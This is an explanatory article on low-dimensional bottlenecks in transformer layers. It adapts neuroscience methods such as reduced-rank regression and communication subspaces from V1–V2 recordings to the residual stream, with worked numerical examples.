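# Low-dimensional bottlenecks in the flow of information through transformer layers

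## What a low-dimensional bottleneck is and where it could occur in a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, turns each piece of a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A low-dimensional bottleneck is a stage in the stack where later activity depends on earlier activity through far fewer directions than the vector has coordinates. For example, if the vector has 4,096 coordinates and the later layers respond to only ten weighted sums of them, the vector could vary in 4,086 other independent ways without any effect downstream.

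Whether trained transformers contain such stages matters mostly to people trying to understand how these networks compute, since ten directions are easier to study than 4,096. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains a method for finding "communication subspaces", the few patterns of activity in one brain area that predict activity in another. Researchers have much more access to a transformer than to a brain, because they can record every activation, inspect every weight, and rerun the same input after changing a single number. Each kind of access allows a different way of counting dimensions, and the results can differ for the same model.

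### The residual stream and what reads from it

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, its embedding. The number d is the model's width. It is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, and 4,096 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. From there on every token position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs the update

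h_next = h + f(h)

where f stands for everything the layer computes. The bare h on the right-hand side is the skip connection: the layer passes its input on unchanged and adds a correction. The stream at any depth is therefore just the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer, however distant, unless some layer in between adds the negative and so cancels it. The individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix to match, and obtain a model with identical behaviour. Anyone looking for a bottleneck has to look for directions, which may mix all 768 coordinates.

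The correction f(h) has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head uses its query-key matrix, W_QK, to compute a score for each pair of positions, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine where the head attends. The head uses them to average the streams at the current and earlier positions, then multiplies the average by its output-value matrix, W_OV, which determines what information it moves. It adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention moves information between positions.

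The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately. It typically has four neurons for every coordinate of the stream. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream h with a fixed vector r, applies a nonlinear function g, and adds g(r·h) times another fixed vector w to the stream. To "read" from the stream just means to multiply it by a fixed matrix or vector, and to "write" means to add to it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out the sum component by component, so that the input to any head splits exactly into contributions from identifiable earlier heads and neurons. Layer normalisation complicates this because it rescales the stream before each read by a factor that depends on the whole vector.

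### Rank, singular values and soft counts

A direction is a unit vector, and the stream's value along it is the dot product of the stream and that vector. The linear combinations of a few directions form a subspace. Two independent directions, for example, span a plane. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The output of a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 2 depends only on the part of the input that lies in a single plane, and the matrix sends everything perpendicular to that plane to zero.

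The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of separate paths. Each path connects one input direction to one output direction with a non-negative gain, called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions. The matrix's rank is the number of paths with a gain above zero. Wu and Pillow note that the r paths with the largest gains form the best rank-r approximation of the matrix, in squared error. A lot of later work relies on this property.

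Principal components come from applying similar algebra to activations instead of to a weight matrix. One collects activations over many texts, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance of the activations along it, whereas a singular value of a weight matrix measures how strongly the matrix passes a direction on. A matrix can therefore strongly pass on a direction along which the activations don't vary, or block one along which they vary a lot.

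Singular values in trained networks are rarely exactly zero, so the plain rank is usually as high as the shape of the matrix allows and conveys little. Researchers turn to soft counts. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divide the singular values by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting proportions and take its exponential. Work on transformers often squares the singular values first, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, do:

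p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The usual count for activations is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define on the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix:

participation ratio = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Four equal singular values give an effective rank and a participation ratio of 4. For the effective rank, each proportion p is 1/4, so the entropy is log 4 and its exponential is 4. For the participation ratio, if c is the common squared value, the result is (4c)² / (4c²) = 4. The measures differ when the singular values are unequal. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is still 4, but the effective rank is 1.18 and the participation ratio of the squares is 1.06. Roy and Vetterli's original effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values,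 is 2.21 for the same matrix, so readers need to know whether each paper squared the values before comparing effective ranks across papers.

The estimated participation ratio is also too low when the sample contains few texts. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues find that the reciprocal of the ordinary estimate is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the true participation ratio. In a transformer one can record every coordinate, which removes the 1/Q term, but the 1/P term remains. If a stream's 4,096 coordinates all varied equally and independently, its true participation ratio would be 4,096, but the estimate from 1,000 texts would be roughly 800.

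### Four questions that three dimensions can separate

"How many dimensions does the information pass through?" can mean at least four things, and a stream with only three coordinates is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the coordinates x, y and z vary independently from text to text, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. A later component produces two outputs, 10y and z, and does not use x. The sign of z determines which of two names the model prints next, while 10y affects some other part of the prediction.

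The variances are 100, 1 and 1, so the activations occupy about 1.04 dimensions as measured by the participation ratio, and x alone accounts for 98% of the variance. Keeping only the first principal component would therefore keep the one coordinate that affects nothing. Wu and Pillow, who draw a similar picture with three input neurons, would call x a private direction. Elhage and colleagues ran principal component analysis on token embeddings from real models and found that, in wide models, the embeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. This finding doesn't show which parts of the embeddings later layers read.

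The number of dimensions that the weights let one component pass to another can differ from the number that vary on actual text. In the example, the weights let two dimensions through, y and z, even if z never varies on any text. Wang describes a map drawn from weights as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic". In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the matrices of heads in GPT-2 small into their singular-value paths. They compared each path with the matrices of later heads using the composition score, which measures how much one matrix reads of what another writes. For two of the three types of connection they examined, one or two paths accounted for most of the link.

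Sensitivity also depends on the gains. The map from the three coordinates to the two outputs has singular values 10 and 1, so its effective rank is about 1.06, and a small random change to the stream affects the outputs almost entirely through y. In a real network the gains change with the input, so researchers compute them at a given input from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a later state with respect to an earlier one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of a possible 4,096.

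The last quantity is the number of directions that one must change to alter a particular behaviour. Changing z is enough to switch the printed name, and no change to x or y can switch it, although z has only 1% of the variance and 1% of the squared gain. Finding this number in a trained model requires an intervention. Merullo and colleagues, for instance, replaced the output of one GPT-2 head with a vector along a single direction, and scaled that vector to control which of two names a later head would avoid.

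Three of the four answers in the example are approximately one, but each of the three refers to a different direction. Reporting only "one dimension" would hide this difference.

The example exaggerates in one respect, since the directions of largest variance in real transformers are seldom unused. Wang removed the top two principal components of the middle-layer activations from GPT-2's stream at every layer, and the loss on ordinary text rose by 7.0 nats, a very large increase. Removing two directions chosen from the weights raised the loss by only 1.6 nats, but it did slightly more damage to the model's ability to copy repeated text, eliminating 92.3% of that ability compared with 87.4% for the principal components. Removing a random pair of directions raised the loss by 0.1 nats. Part of the harm from removing the large components may come through layer normalisation. In the toy stream,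 for example, if x shrank, rescaling would enlarge y and z even though nothing reads x. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of losing whatever the components encode.

### Limits that the architecture sets

A transformer's architecture imposes some bottlenecks before any training. Each attention head in GPT-2 small projects the 768 numbers of the residual stream down to 64, its head width, and then back up to 768, so the 768-by-768 matrices W_QK and W_OV have rank at most 64. The head can therefore move at most 64 independent numbers from any one position, and its output lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Its queries, keys and values may each read a different subspace of that size. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head widths. A single MLP neuron reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction.

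Any link between two heads has rank 64 or less, even in a model with random weights, so a low-rank link is not a discovery in itself. Merullo and colleagues' result is informative because they found only one or two paths out of 64.

A layer as a whole has no comparable limit. Twelve heads of width 64 could together write to all 768 dimensions, the MLP has about 3,000 neurons, and the skip connection passes on the entire stream. If later layers do depend on earlier ones through only a few directions, training must have caused this, either because later components read only a small part of the stream or because the layers in between amplify a few directions until they dominate the rest.

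There is some reason to expect a transformer to use most of the stream's width instead. Elhage and colleagues call even the full width a "bottleneck" because it is small compared with the amount of computation around it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and as many again will read from it later. Leaving most of the width unused would therefore seem wasteful.

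### Why a few dimensions can hold many features

A model can represent more features, or distinct properties of the input, than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. A linear network kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, much as principal component analysis would. When the researchers added a ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and made each feature active only rarely, the network stored more features than it had dimensions. This is called superposition. For example, one network stored five features in two dimensions.

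Five unit vectors, A to E, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, illustrate superposition. Each represents a feature, and a feature's reading is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only A is active, at strength 1, A reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a constant offset of −0.31 removes the false signals at the neighbours. If A and C are both active at strength 1, their directions are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, so each reads 0.19, while B, the inactive feature between them, reads 0.62. After the offset and ReLU, only B remains. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse enough that such collisions are rare. A real stream has room for far more features than a plane, since a space of hundreds of dimensions contains vastly more nearly perpendicular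 directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

A ten-dimensional channel might carry hundreds of features, provided that few are active at once. This qualifies Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the low effective rank of the composed Jacobian is an upper bound on how many independent features one forward pass can carry from embedding to output. The rank may roughly limit how many quantities can vary independently around a given input, but different features can still use the same few dimensions on different inputs, and the rank does not limit how many do so.

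Superposition also complicates the study of weights, because some connections arise only as its by-product. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these connections as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, beyond single examples.

It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to language models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. But at least one small subspace in GPT-2 seems to hold more items than it has dimensions. Merullo and colleagues found that the model uses a three-dimensional subspace to index the items of a list by position, and they attribute part of the model's difficulty in recalling items from long lists to crowding within that subspace.

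## How neuroscientists find the few patterns that link two brain areas

The idea that one stage of a network might depend on another through only a few directions comes from recordings of monkeys' visual cortex. Visual signals reach the primary visual cortex, V1, before its neighbour V2, and dense connections link the two areas in both directions. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded from both areas at once and found that V2 activity was related to only a small set of V1 activity patterns. The article draws on Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), which describes the recordings and the checks on them in more detail. The study's main tool, reduced-rank regression, needs only two sets of vectors from the same moments, so researchers can also use it to relate one transformer layer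 to another.

### The V1 and V2 recordings

The data came from three anaesthetised macaques facing a screen that showed drifting stripes at one of eight orientations. An array of 96 electrodes recorded 88 to 159 neurons in the output layers of V1, and movable electrodes recorded 24 to 37 neurons in the middle layers of V2, the main target of those output layers. The neurons in the two areas responded to overlapping patches of the visual field, which made direct connections between them more likely. Each orientation appeared 400 times, and Semedo counted every neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) in ten 100-millisecond windows per presentation. This gave 4,000 pairs of vectors for each orientation. Five sessions with eight orientations each made 40 data sets.

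Both areas respond to the stripes, so their activity would rise and fall together even if no signal passed between them. To remove this effect, Semedo subtracted each neuron's average response at each moment after the stripes appeared, leaving the fluctuations from one presentation to the next. When Semedo paired V1 activity from one presentation with V2 activity from another, V1 no longer predicted V2, so the predictions depended on fluctuations that the two areas shared during the same presentation. V2 probably transforms its input nonlinearly, but a linear approximation can still describe small fluctuations around a fixed average response.

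A low number of dimensions needs a comparison to be meaningful, since 25 neurons that all behaved alike would need only one. Semedo therefore set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target, matching the V2 population in number and spread of firing rates, and used the remaining V1 neurons, the source, to predict the activity of both targets. The predictions explained 15.2% of the variance in V2 and 12.9% in the target V1 neurons, so the links were about equally strong.

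These percentages are low, though a single V1 neuron predicted only a little over 1%. In Semedo's simulations, either random variation in spiking or recording only a small fraction of the source neurons was enough to keep predictions in roughly this range. The later claims about a few directions concern the predictable 15% of V2's fluctuations, and the recordings don't show how many directions the other 85% would need.

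### Reduced-rank regression step by step

An ordinary linear regression predicts each V2 neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the V1 neurons' activity, with separate weights for each V2 neuron. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of V1 activity, so 25 V2 neurons have 25 directions. Some of these may be redundant. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two V1 neurons, and one V2 neuron follows x₁ + x₂ while another follows 2(x₁ + x₂), both have the same direction. Reduced-rank regression finds the best linear predictions when all the directions must lie in an m-dimensional subspace.

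Let X be a matrix with one row per time window and one column per source neuron, and let Y be the matching matrix for the target neurons, both with their means subtracted. The problem is to choose the coefficient matrix B that minimises

‖Y − XB‖², subject to rank(B) ≤ m

where the double bars with the exponent denote the sum of all squared entries. The solution takes four steps:

1. Fit an ordinary regression, B_OLS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. With few samples or noisy data, use ridge regression, (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, in which the constant λ penalises large weights.
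2. Compute the predictions Ŷ = XB_OLS and find their top m principal directions. Place these in the columns of a matrix V.
3. Project the coefficients onto those directions: B_RRR = B_OLS V Vᵀ.
4. Repeat for several values of m and choose among them by cross-validation, which scores each fit on data that played no part in it.

The method works because the errors of an ordinary regression, Y − Ŷ, are uncorrelated with every linear combination of the source neurons. Wu and Pillow use this fact to split the total error for any B into two parts:

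‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

‖Y − Ŷ‖² does not depend on B, so minimizing the error means bringing XB as close as possible to Ŷ using only m dimensions. Projecting Ŷ onto its top m principal directions, the columns of V, gives the closest approximation. The projected predictions, ŶVVᵀ, equal X times B_OLS V Vᵀ, so a coefficient matrix of rank m can produce them exactly. Each of the m columns of B_OLS V gives the weights for one sum of source activity, and the model computes every prediction from these m sums. Semedo calls the columns predictive dimensions, and together they span the communication subspace.

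The value of m depends on how it is chosen from the cross-validation scores. Semedo chose the smallest m that scored within one standard error of the best. Wu and Pillow chose the m with the best score when they analysed an example session from the same project, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. The penalty also matters. In that session, ordinary reduced-rank regression scored best at rank 4, while the ridge version predicted better at every rank and kept improving up to rank 7, so adding the penalty raised the estimate from 4 to 7.

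### A small case, and how other methods would treat it

Suppose four source neurons, A to D, vary independently. A has no effect on the target area, while B, C and D each drive one target neuron, which also has its own noise. In the table, "Predictable variance" is the variance the source neuron contributes to its target. The last column gives the method that would select that source neuron if limited to one dimension.

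| Source neuron | Variance | Weight | Noise variance in target | Predictable variance | Correlation with target | Method that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | Principal components regression |
| B | 9 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 0.60 | Reduced-rank regression |
| C | 1 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.50 | Low-rank approximation of the weights |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.89 | Canonical correlation analysis |

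With unlimited data, the ordinary regression recovers the weights exactly. Its predictions for the three target neurons have variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the neurons' total variance, including noise, is 42.25. At m = 1, the projection keeps only the link from B and predicts 9/42.25, or 21%, of the target variance. Adding C at m = 2 raises this to 31%, and adding D at m = 3 raises it to 33%, the most any linear model can achieve here. In a real recording, noise could easily hide a gain of two percentage points, and cross-validation might then select two dimensions even though three links exist.

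Taking the best rank-1 approximation of the weights instead of the predictions selects C, which has the largest weight but predicts only 9% of the target variance. Wu and Pillow explain that the variance a link contributes is the source variance multiplied by the square of the weight. C's larger weight doesn't make up for its small variance. The two methods give the same result when the source varies equally in all directions.

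Principal components regression first reduces the source's activity to its directions of largest variance, without using the target's activity, and then fits a regression to the target. In this example it would keep A and predict nothing, just as the first principal component of the three-coordinate stream kept the one coordinate that had no effect.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of source neurons and the weighted sum of target neurons that correlate most strongly. It treats the two areas symmetrically and does not favor sums that explain more variance, so it selects D, whose target has very little noise, although D accounts for only 2% of the total target variance. Rescaling every target neuron to a variance of 1 would change the predictable variances of B, C and D to 0.36, 0.25 and 0.80, and reduced-rank regression would then select D too. Wu and Pillow show that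 the two methods agree in general once the target activity is whitened, meaning transformed so that it varies equally in every direction. The result therefore depends on how the activity is scaled. Semedo repeated the V1–V2 analysis after giving every neuron the same variance and obtained similar results, which makes it unlikely that a few very active neurons produced the subspace.

### Fewer dimensions between areas than within one

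Across the 40 data sets, Semedo needed an average of 2.2 dimensions of V1 activity to predict V2, compared with 3.5 to predict the target V1 neurons. The reduced-rank model predicted 15.0% of V2's variance, almost as much as the full model's 15.2%.

V2 activity took fewer dimensions to predict than V1 activity, even though it was more complex. Semedo measured the complexity of each target population with factor analysis, which separates fluctuations that neurons share from those particular to one neuron, and counted the dimensions of the shared part. V2 had 5.0 such dimensions and the target V1 population had 3.7. Predicting the V1 target from other V1 neurons took about as many dimensions as the target had, whereas predicting V2 took fewer than half as many as V2 had.

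The directions that predicted V2 also differed from those along which the source V1 neurons varied most. To predict V2 equally well, Semedo almost always needed more of the largest shared fluctuations in V1 than predictive dimensions. For predicting the target V1 neurons, the largest fluctuations did nearly as well as the predictive dimensions. Principal components regression would therefore have described the links within V1 reasonably well but the link to V2 poorly.

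Semedo also removed parts of the source activity in V1 and fitted the predictions again. Removing the directions that predicted V2 eliminated the ability to predict V2, as expected, but left 31% of the ability to predict the target V1 neurons. Removing the same number of directions that best predicted the target V1 neurons left 24% of the ability to predict V2. The two targets therefore depend on different parts of the source activity, but these parts overlap considerably, since removing the directions for one target eliminated most of the ability to predict the other.

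The number of dimensions might be low simply because only a fraction of V1 neurons send connections to V2. To test this, Semedo simulated 10,000 source neurons, of which 5% projected to 30 target neurons, and sampled 100 of the source neurons at random. Regression gave an estimate of 15.6 dimensions, almost the same as the 15.2 it gave when every source neuron projected to the target. Because source neurons fluctuate together, even those with no connection to the target help to predict its activity. The estimate fell to 4.6 only when Semedo built the connections from five basic patterns of weights, so sparse wiring alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The simulation also shows that the estimate can be far too low, since the connections not limited to those five patterns had 30 dimensions.

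The estimate of 2.2 dimensions between V1 and V2 depends on the amount of data and the range of stimuli. With 100 presentations per orientation instead of 400, Semedo found only one dimension for both V2 and the target V1 neurons, and the difference between the two targets grew with more data. Pooling all eight orientations raised the counts to 5.2 for V2 and 9.7 for the target V1 neurons. Wu and Pillow warn that communication can be low-dimensional under each condition and still be high-dimensional across all of them. Eight orientations of stripes are a small part of what a monkey sees, and the count might well keep rising with richer images. The finding that there are fewer dimensions between the areas than within V1 is better supported than any particular count.

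The subspace changed somewhat with the stimulus. Directions fitted at one orientation retained about 75% of the best performance when Semedo used them for stripes at right angles to the originals. When tested on the complete activity, which includes the average responses to the stripes, directions fitted to the fluctuations alone achieved 85% of the performance of directions fitted to the complete activity, compared with 16% for random directions. Semedo also found low-dimensional links in alert monkeys, between V1 and the more distant visual area V4, so anaesthesia cannot fully explain them.

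### Private, null and potent directions

A V1 direction that is private with respect to V2 doesn't help predict V2's activity, but it may help predict other V1 neurons or a third area. Studies of movement more often use the terms null and potent directions. Given a matrix of weights from a source to a target, changes along a null direction leave the target's input unchanged because their effects cancel in every weighted sum. For example, if a target neuron receives x₁ + x₂, the summed activity of two source neurons, then raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 is a null change. Potent directions are perpendicular to all the null directions, and changes along them alter the target's input.

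In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model of cortical activity*, Thivierge and Pilzak (2022) describe how this could help an animal plan a reach without moving. The areas that prepare a movement also control the muscles. Preparatory activity can develop without triggering movement if it stays within the null directions of the connection to the muscles, and movement starts when the activity shifts into the potent directions. Semedo proposes a similar use for communication subspaces. An area that projects to two others could send a signal to only one of them by placing it along a direction that is potent for that target and null for the other. The source would need to change only its pattern of activity, not its connections. A simulation in Semedo's thesis shows that this can work, but the recordings don't show that V1 uses it.

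A linear map from 111 source neurons to 37 target neurons has rank at most 37, so at least 74 directions in the source must be null whatever the biology. To rule out this effect of unequal sample sizes, Thivierge and Pilzak drew 37 of the 111 V1 neurons in their data to match the 37 in V2. They still found that null directions dominated the link between the areas. In their simulations, changing the proportion of null directions had no systematic effect on firing rates, pairwise correlations or average connection strength, so researchers who rely on those measures could miss such a change.

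Thivierge and Pilzak's regression accounted for about 96% of V2's variance on average, compared with Semedo's 15%. The two percentages are not comparable, because Thivierge and Pilzak smoothed the activity with a sliding window and fitted it within individual trials, whereas Semedo used separate windows and scored the predictions on held-out data. The larger figure does not mean that V1 determines nearly everything in V2.

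### Decision-making and the information bottleneck

In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the V1–V2 study, Durham describes the communication subspace as an "information bottleneck". In the technical sense of the phrase, an information bottleneck turns an input X into a representation Z that keeps as little information about X as possible while being as informative as possible about a required response Y. This information is measured in bits rather than by the number of directions. A single direction with 1,024 equally likely and distinguishable levels carries 10 bits, the same as ten independent directions that each take one of two equally likely values.

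In *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, Kleinman and colleagues use "bottleneck" in its technical sense. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to combine a colour with the arrangement of two targets to choose correctly. Neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the colour, the arrangement and the choice. Downstream, activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, reflected mainly the choice, which is roughly all that area needed to produce the response.

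They then trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to perform the same task. In networks with three areas in sequence, activity in the first area resembled the prefrontal recordings and activity in the third resembled the premotor ones. The researchers could inspect the networks' connections directly, which they could not do in the monkeys, and found that the links from one area to the next mainly passed on the choice. Training produced these links, whereas *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, a study of rats' auditory and prefrontal cortex, joined two model areas with low-rank connections set by hand. Such a model can show that low-rank connections are sufficient for a task, but not that learning would produce them.

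Reviewers of the unrevised preprint by Kleinman and colleagues mostly accepted the analysis of the recordings and the resemblance between the networks and the brain data, but they objected mainly to the explanation. The information bottleneck principle describes a good compression but does not specify where it should happen, so a single transformation could discard the colour just as well as a chain of three areas. One reviewer also pointed out that a linear readout could already extract the choice from the prefrontal cortex and from the first area of the network, so the later areas had no obvious purpose. The researchers had tried networks with two, three and four areas, but not with one.

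The same reviewer suspected that the design of the networks favoured the result. Their forward connections dominated their backward ones, and forward connections can drop a signal in one pass by not lining up with it, while connections within an area have to cancel it actively. The other reviewer noted that the first area received the visual input directly and so might correspond better to the visual cortex than to the prefrontal cortex. The finding that the premotor recordings contain less information about the task still stands, but these objections leave open whether the brain uses several areas in order to achieve that compression. A network with a single area would have been an obvious test.

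### What the regression can mistake for communication, or miss

Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading because it suggests that a signal passes from one area to the other, while the regression only finds correlations. V1 activity might predict V2 activity because a third area drives both, or because signals travel from V2 back to V1. The regression can also be run in reverse, to predict V1 from V2, but a good fit in either direction would not show which way the signals went. Semedo found that when the V2 neurons responded to a different part of the visual field from the V1 neurons, the regression tended to find a single predictive dimension, which coincided with the largest shared fluctuation in V1. A broad fluctuation that reached both areas from elsewhere could produce that result without any direct exchange between the recorded neurons.

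The regression can also fail when the two areas do communicate. Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, simulated a sender network of spiking neurons that projected to a receiver network, with no connections back. Broader or slower inhibition could make either network generate its own patterns of activity. When inhibition was too broad in the sender, its patterns spread to the receiver. The average correlation between a sender neuron and a receiver neuron was 0.085 in that case, but only 0.006 when inhibition was too broad in the receiver instead.

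In the receiver's case, linear measures indicated that communication had failed, although the connections from the sender remained. Gozel and Doiron attribute this to the receiver's own dynamics, which either made its response to the sender nonlinear or became chaotic. A regression may therefore show a weak link between two connected areas because of how the receiving area processes its input. This is a serious problem for interpreting brain recordings, because experimenters usually cannot check the connections separately.

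Semedo had already tested reduced-rank regression on some nonlinear relationships. In simulations where the target responded to the square of a weighted sum, the regression still recovered about the right number of dimensions. A method sensitive to any kind of statistical dependence did find nonlinear links between V1 and V2, but they lay within the subspace that the regression had already identified. This is reassuring for nonlinear links that have a linear component, which Semedo acknowledges the regression needs, but some relationships have none.

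A linear regression that pools all the data can miss multiplicative interactions. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) therefore includes a modulator alongside the source and target populations. The modulator could be the animal's running speed, its pupil diameter or the activity of a third population. Suppose that a target neuron's activity is y = zx, where x is the activity of a source neuron with a mean of zero, and the modulator z is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correlation between x and y is then zero, so a pooled regression finds no predictive dimension, but separate regressions for z = +1 and z = −1 would each find a perfect one-dimensional link. For this reason, the paper calls the subspaces found by reduced-rank regression "additive interaction subspaces" instead of communication subspaces.

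## What changes when the regression is run between transformer layers

To repeat the V1–V2 analysis on a transformer, one feeds the model many texts and saves the residual stream at two depths for every token. Each token's earlier activations form one row of the source matrix X, and its later activations form the matching row of the target matrix Y. The remaining steps are the same as for brain recordings. The held-out data for choosing the rank should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same document resemble each other, and splitting them between the training and held-out data would make the test too easy. Subtracting each column's mean matters because, as Wu and Pillow point out, leaving the means in can add one to the estimated number of dimensions.

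Running the regression between two layers of GPT-2 small takes a 768 × 768 matrix of coefficients and perhaps 100,000 tokens, which one computer can handle easily. Interpreting the result is harder, because a transformer differs from a pair of brain areas in several ways that change what the rank means. The skip connection causes the most trouble.

### The skip connection in four dimensions

A layer adds its output to the stream, so the later state already contains the earlier one. Suppose the stream has four coordinates, x₁ to x₄, that vary independently with variance 1. The layer reads only x₁ and adds twice its value to the second coordinate:

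update = (0, 2x₁, 0, 0)

next state = (x₁, x₂ + 2x₁, x₃, x₄)

A rank-one map predicts the update perfectly, because the update depends on a single number. But predicting the next state perfectly takes rank four, because the skip connection passes on all four coordinates and the update doesn't destroy any of them. One can still recover x₂ by subtracting twice the next state's first coordinate from its second.

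The table gives the share of variance that the best map of each rank explains. In the last column, x₄ has a variance of 100 instead of 1.

| Rank | Update | Next state, all variances 1 | Next state, x₄ with variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A large variance in x₄ makes the next state look almost one-dimensional, even though the layer neither reads nor changes x₄. When the layer's updates are small compared with the residual stream, the next state is nearly a copy of the current one, so reduced-rank regression selects nearly the same directions as principal component analysis. Those directions describe how the activations vary but give little information about what the layer uses.

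The remedy is to regress the update, Y − X, on X. With no rank limit or penalty, this is equivalent to regressing the next state, Y, on X, because if B is the best matrix for predicting the next state, then B − I is the best for predicting the update, where I is the identity matrix. With a rank limit or a ridge penalty, the two regressions are no longer equivalent. The ridge penalty pulls coefficients towards zero. In the update regression, zero coefficients predict that the layer changes nothing, which is a more sensible default than predicting that the stream vanishes, as they do in the next-state regression.

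The effect is visible in real models. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the best linear map predicts each layer's state from the state before it. All the decoder models tested scored close to 1, but a layer that did nothing would also score 1. The scores fell significantly when the researchers subtracted the earlier state from the later one, which removed the part that the skip connection copies. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same kind of score to text and image tokens in multimodal models and also leaves out the copied part.

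Regressing the update can also miss a bottleneck. If a layer erased x₂, x₃ and x₄ by adding their negatives, the update would have rank three, even though only one dimension would survive in the next state. A search for bottlenecks therefore needs both the rank of the update, which is the number of directions the layer responds to, and the rank of the next state, which is the number that remain afterwards.

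### Texts instead of repeated trials

Semedo studied how responses to the same stripes fluctuated around their average. A transformer that receives the same text twice produces the same activations, apart from rounding errors, so subtracting the average response to each text would leave nothing to analyse. All the variation comes from differences between texts, which the researcher chooses. With the same weights, the regression might need only a few directions for a collection of weather reports but many more for a mixture of weather reports, legal contracts and computer code. In V1 and V2, too, pooling eight orientations of stripes more than doubled the number of directions needed.

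The usual method of choosing the rank with the best score also works less well without noise. In a brain recording, noise hides weak links. In a transformer, with enough tokens, any direction with a real linear relation to the target improves the score at least slightly, so the best-scoring rank can rise towards the full width as the data grow.

Researchers must instead choose how much of the target to explain. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, uses the smallest rank that reaches 90% of the full regression's explained variance. In the four-coordinate example, with the next state as the target, that rule gives three dimensions when the variances are equal and one when x₄ dominates. Wu and Pillow suggest a softer count, the participation ratio of the predictions, because two dimensions might account for 95% of the variance predicted by a rank-ten map.

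In V2, the unexplained part of the target came from noise, unrecorded inputs and nonlinearity, but between two transformer layers, given enough data, it comes only from nonlinearity and other token positions.

### Other positions and later layers

Attention makes those other positions important. A head that always attends to the previous token outputs, at each position, W_OV times the normalised stream one position back. The current token's stream predicts this output only to the extent that neighbouring words are related, so a position-by-position regression might find a weak link of a few dimensions even if the head copies 64 numbers. Using the attention-weighted average of the streams as the source would fix this, but the regression would then mostly recover W_OV, which anyone with the model already has. The attention weights depend on products of queries and keys, which a linear fit can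 miss, as it missed the product y = zx in the example with a modulator.

The regression could instead include every position in the source. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), only the residual stream carries information between components, across positions as well as layers. The complete source for an update at the 100th token is therefore the stream at all 100 positions, which in GPT-2 small is 76,800 numbers. Fitting that many coefficients would take far more text. For an MLP update, the stream at one position is enough, because MLPs process each position separately.

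Private directions also behave differently in a transformer. V1 activity that has no effect on V2 can reach a third area only through V1's other connections. In the residual stream, a direction that the next layer ignores stays available to every later layer. Suppose four successive layers read x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in turn. Each update has rank one, but together the layers use all four coordinates. So the model might have no bottleneck even if every pair of neighbouring layers had a low-rank link.

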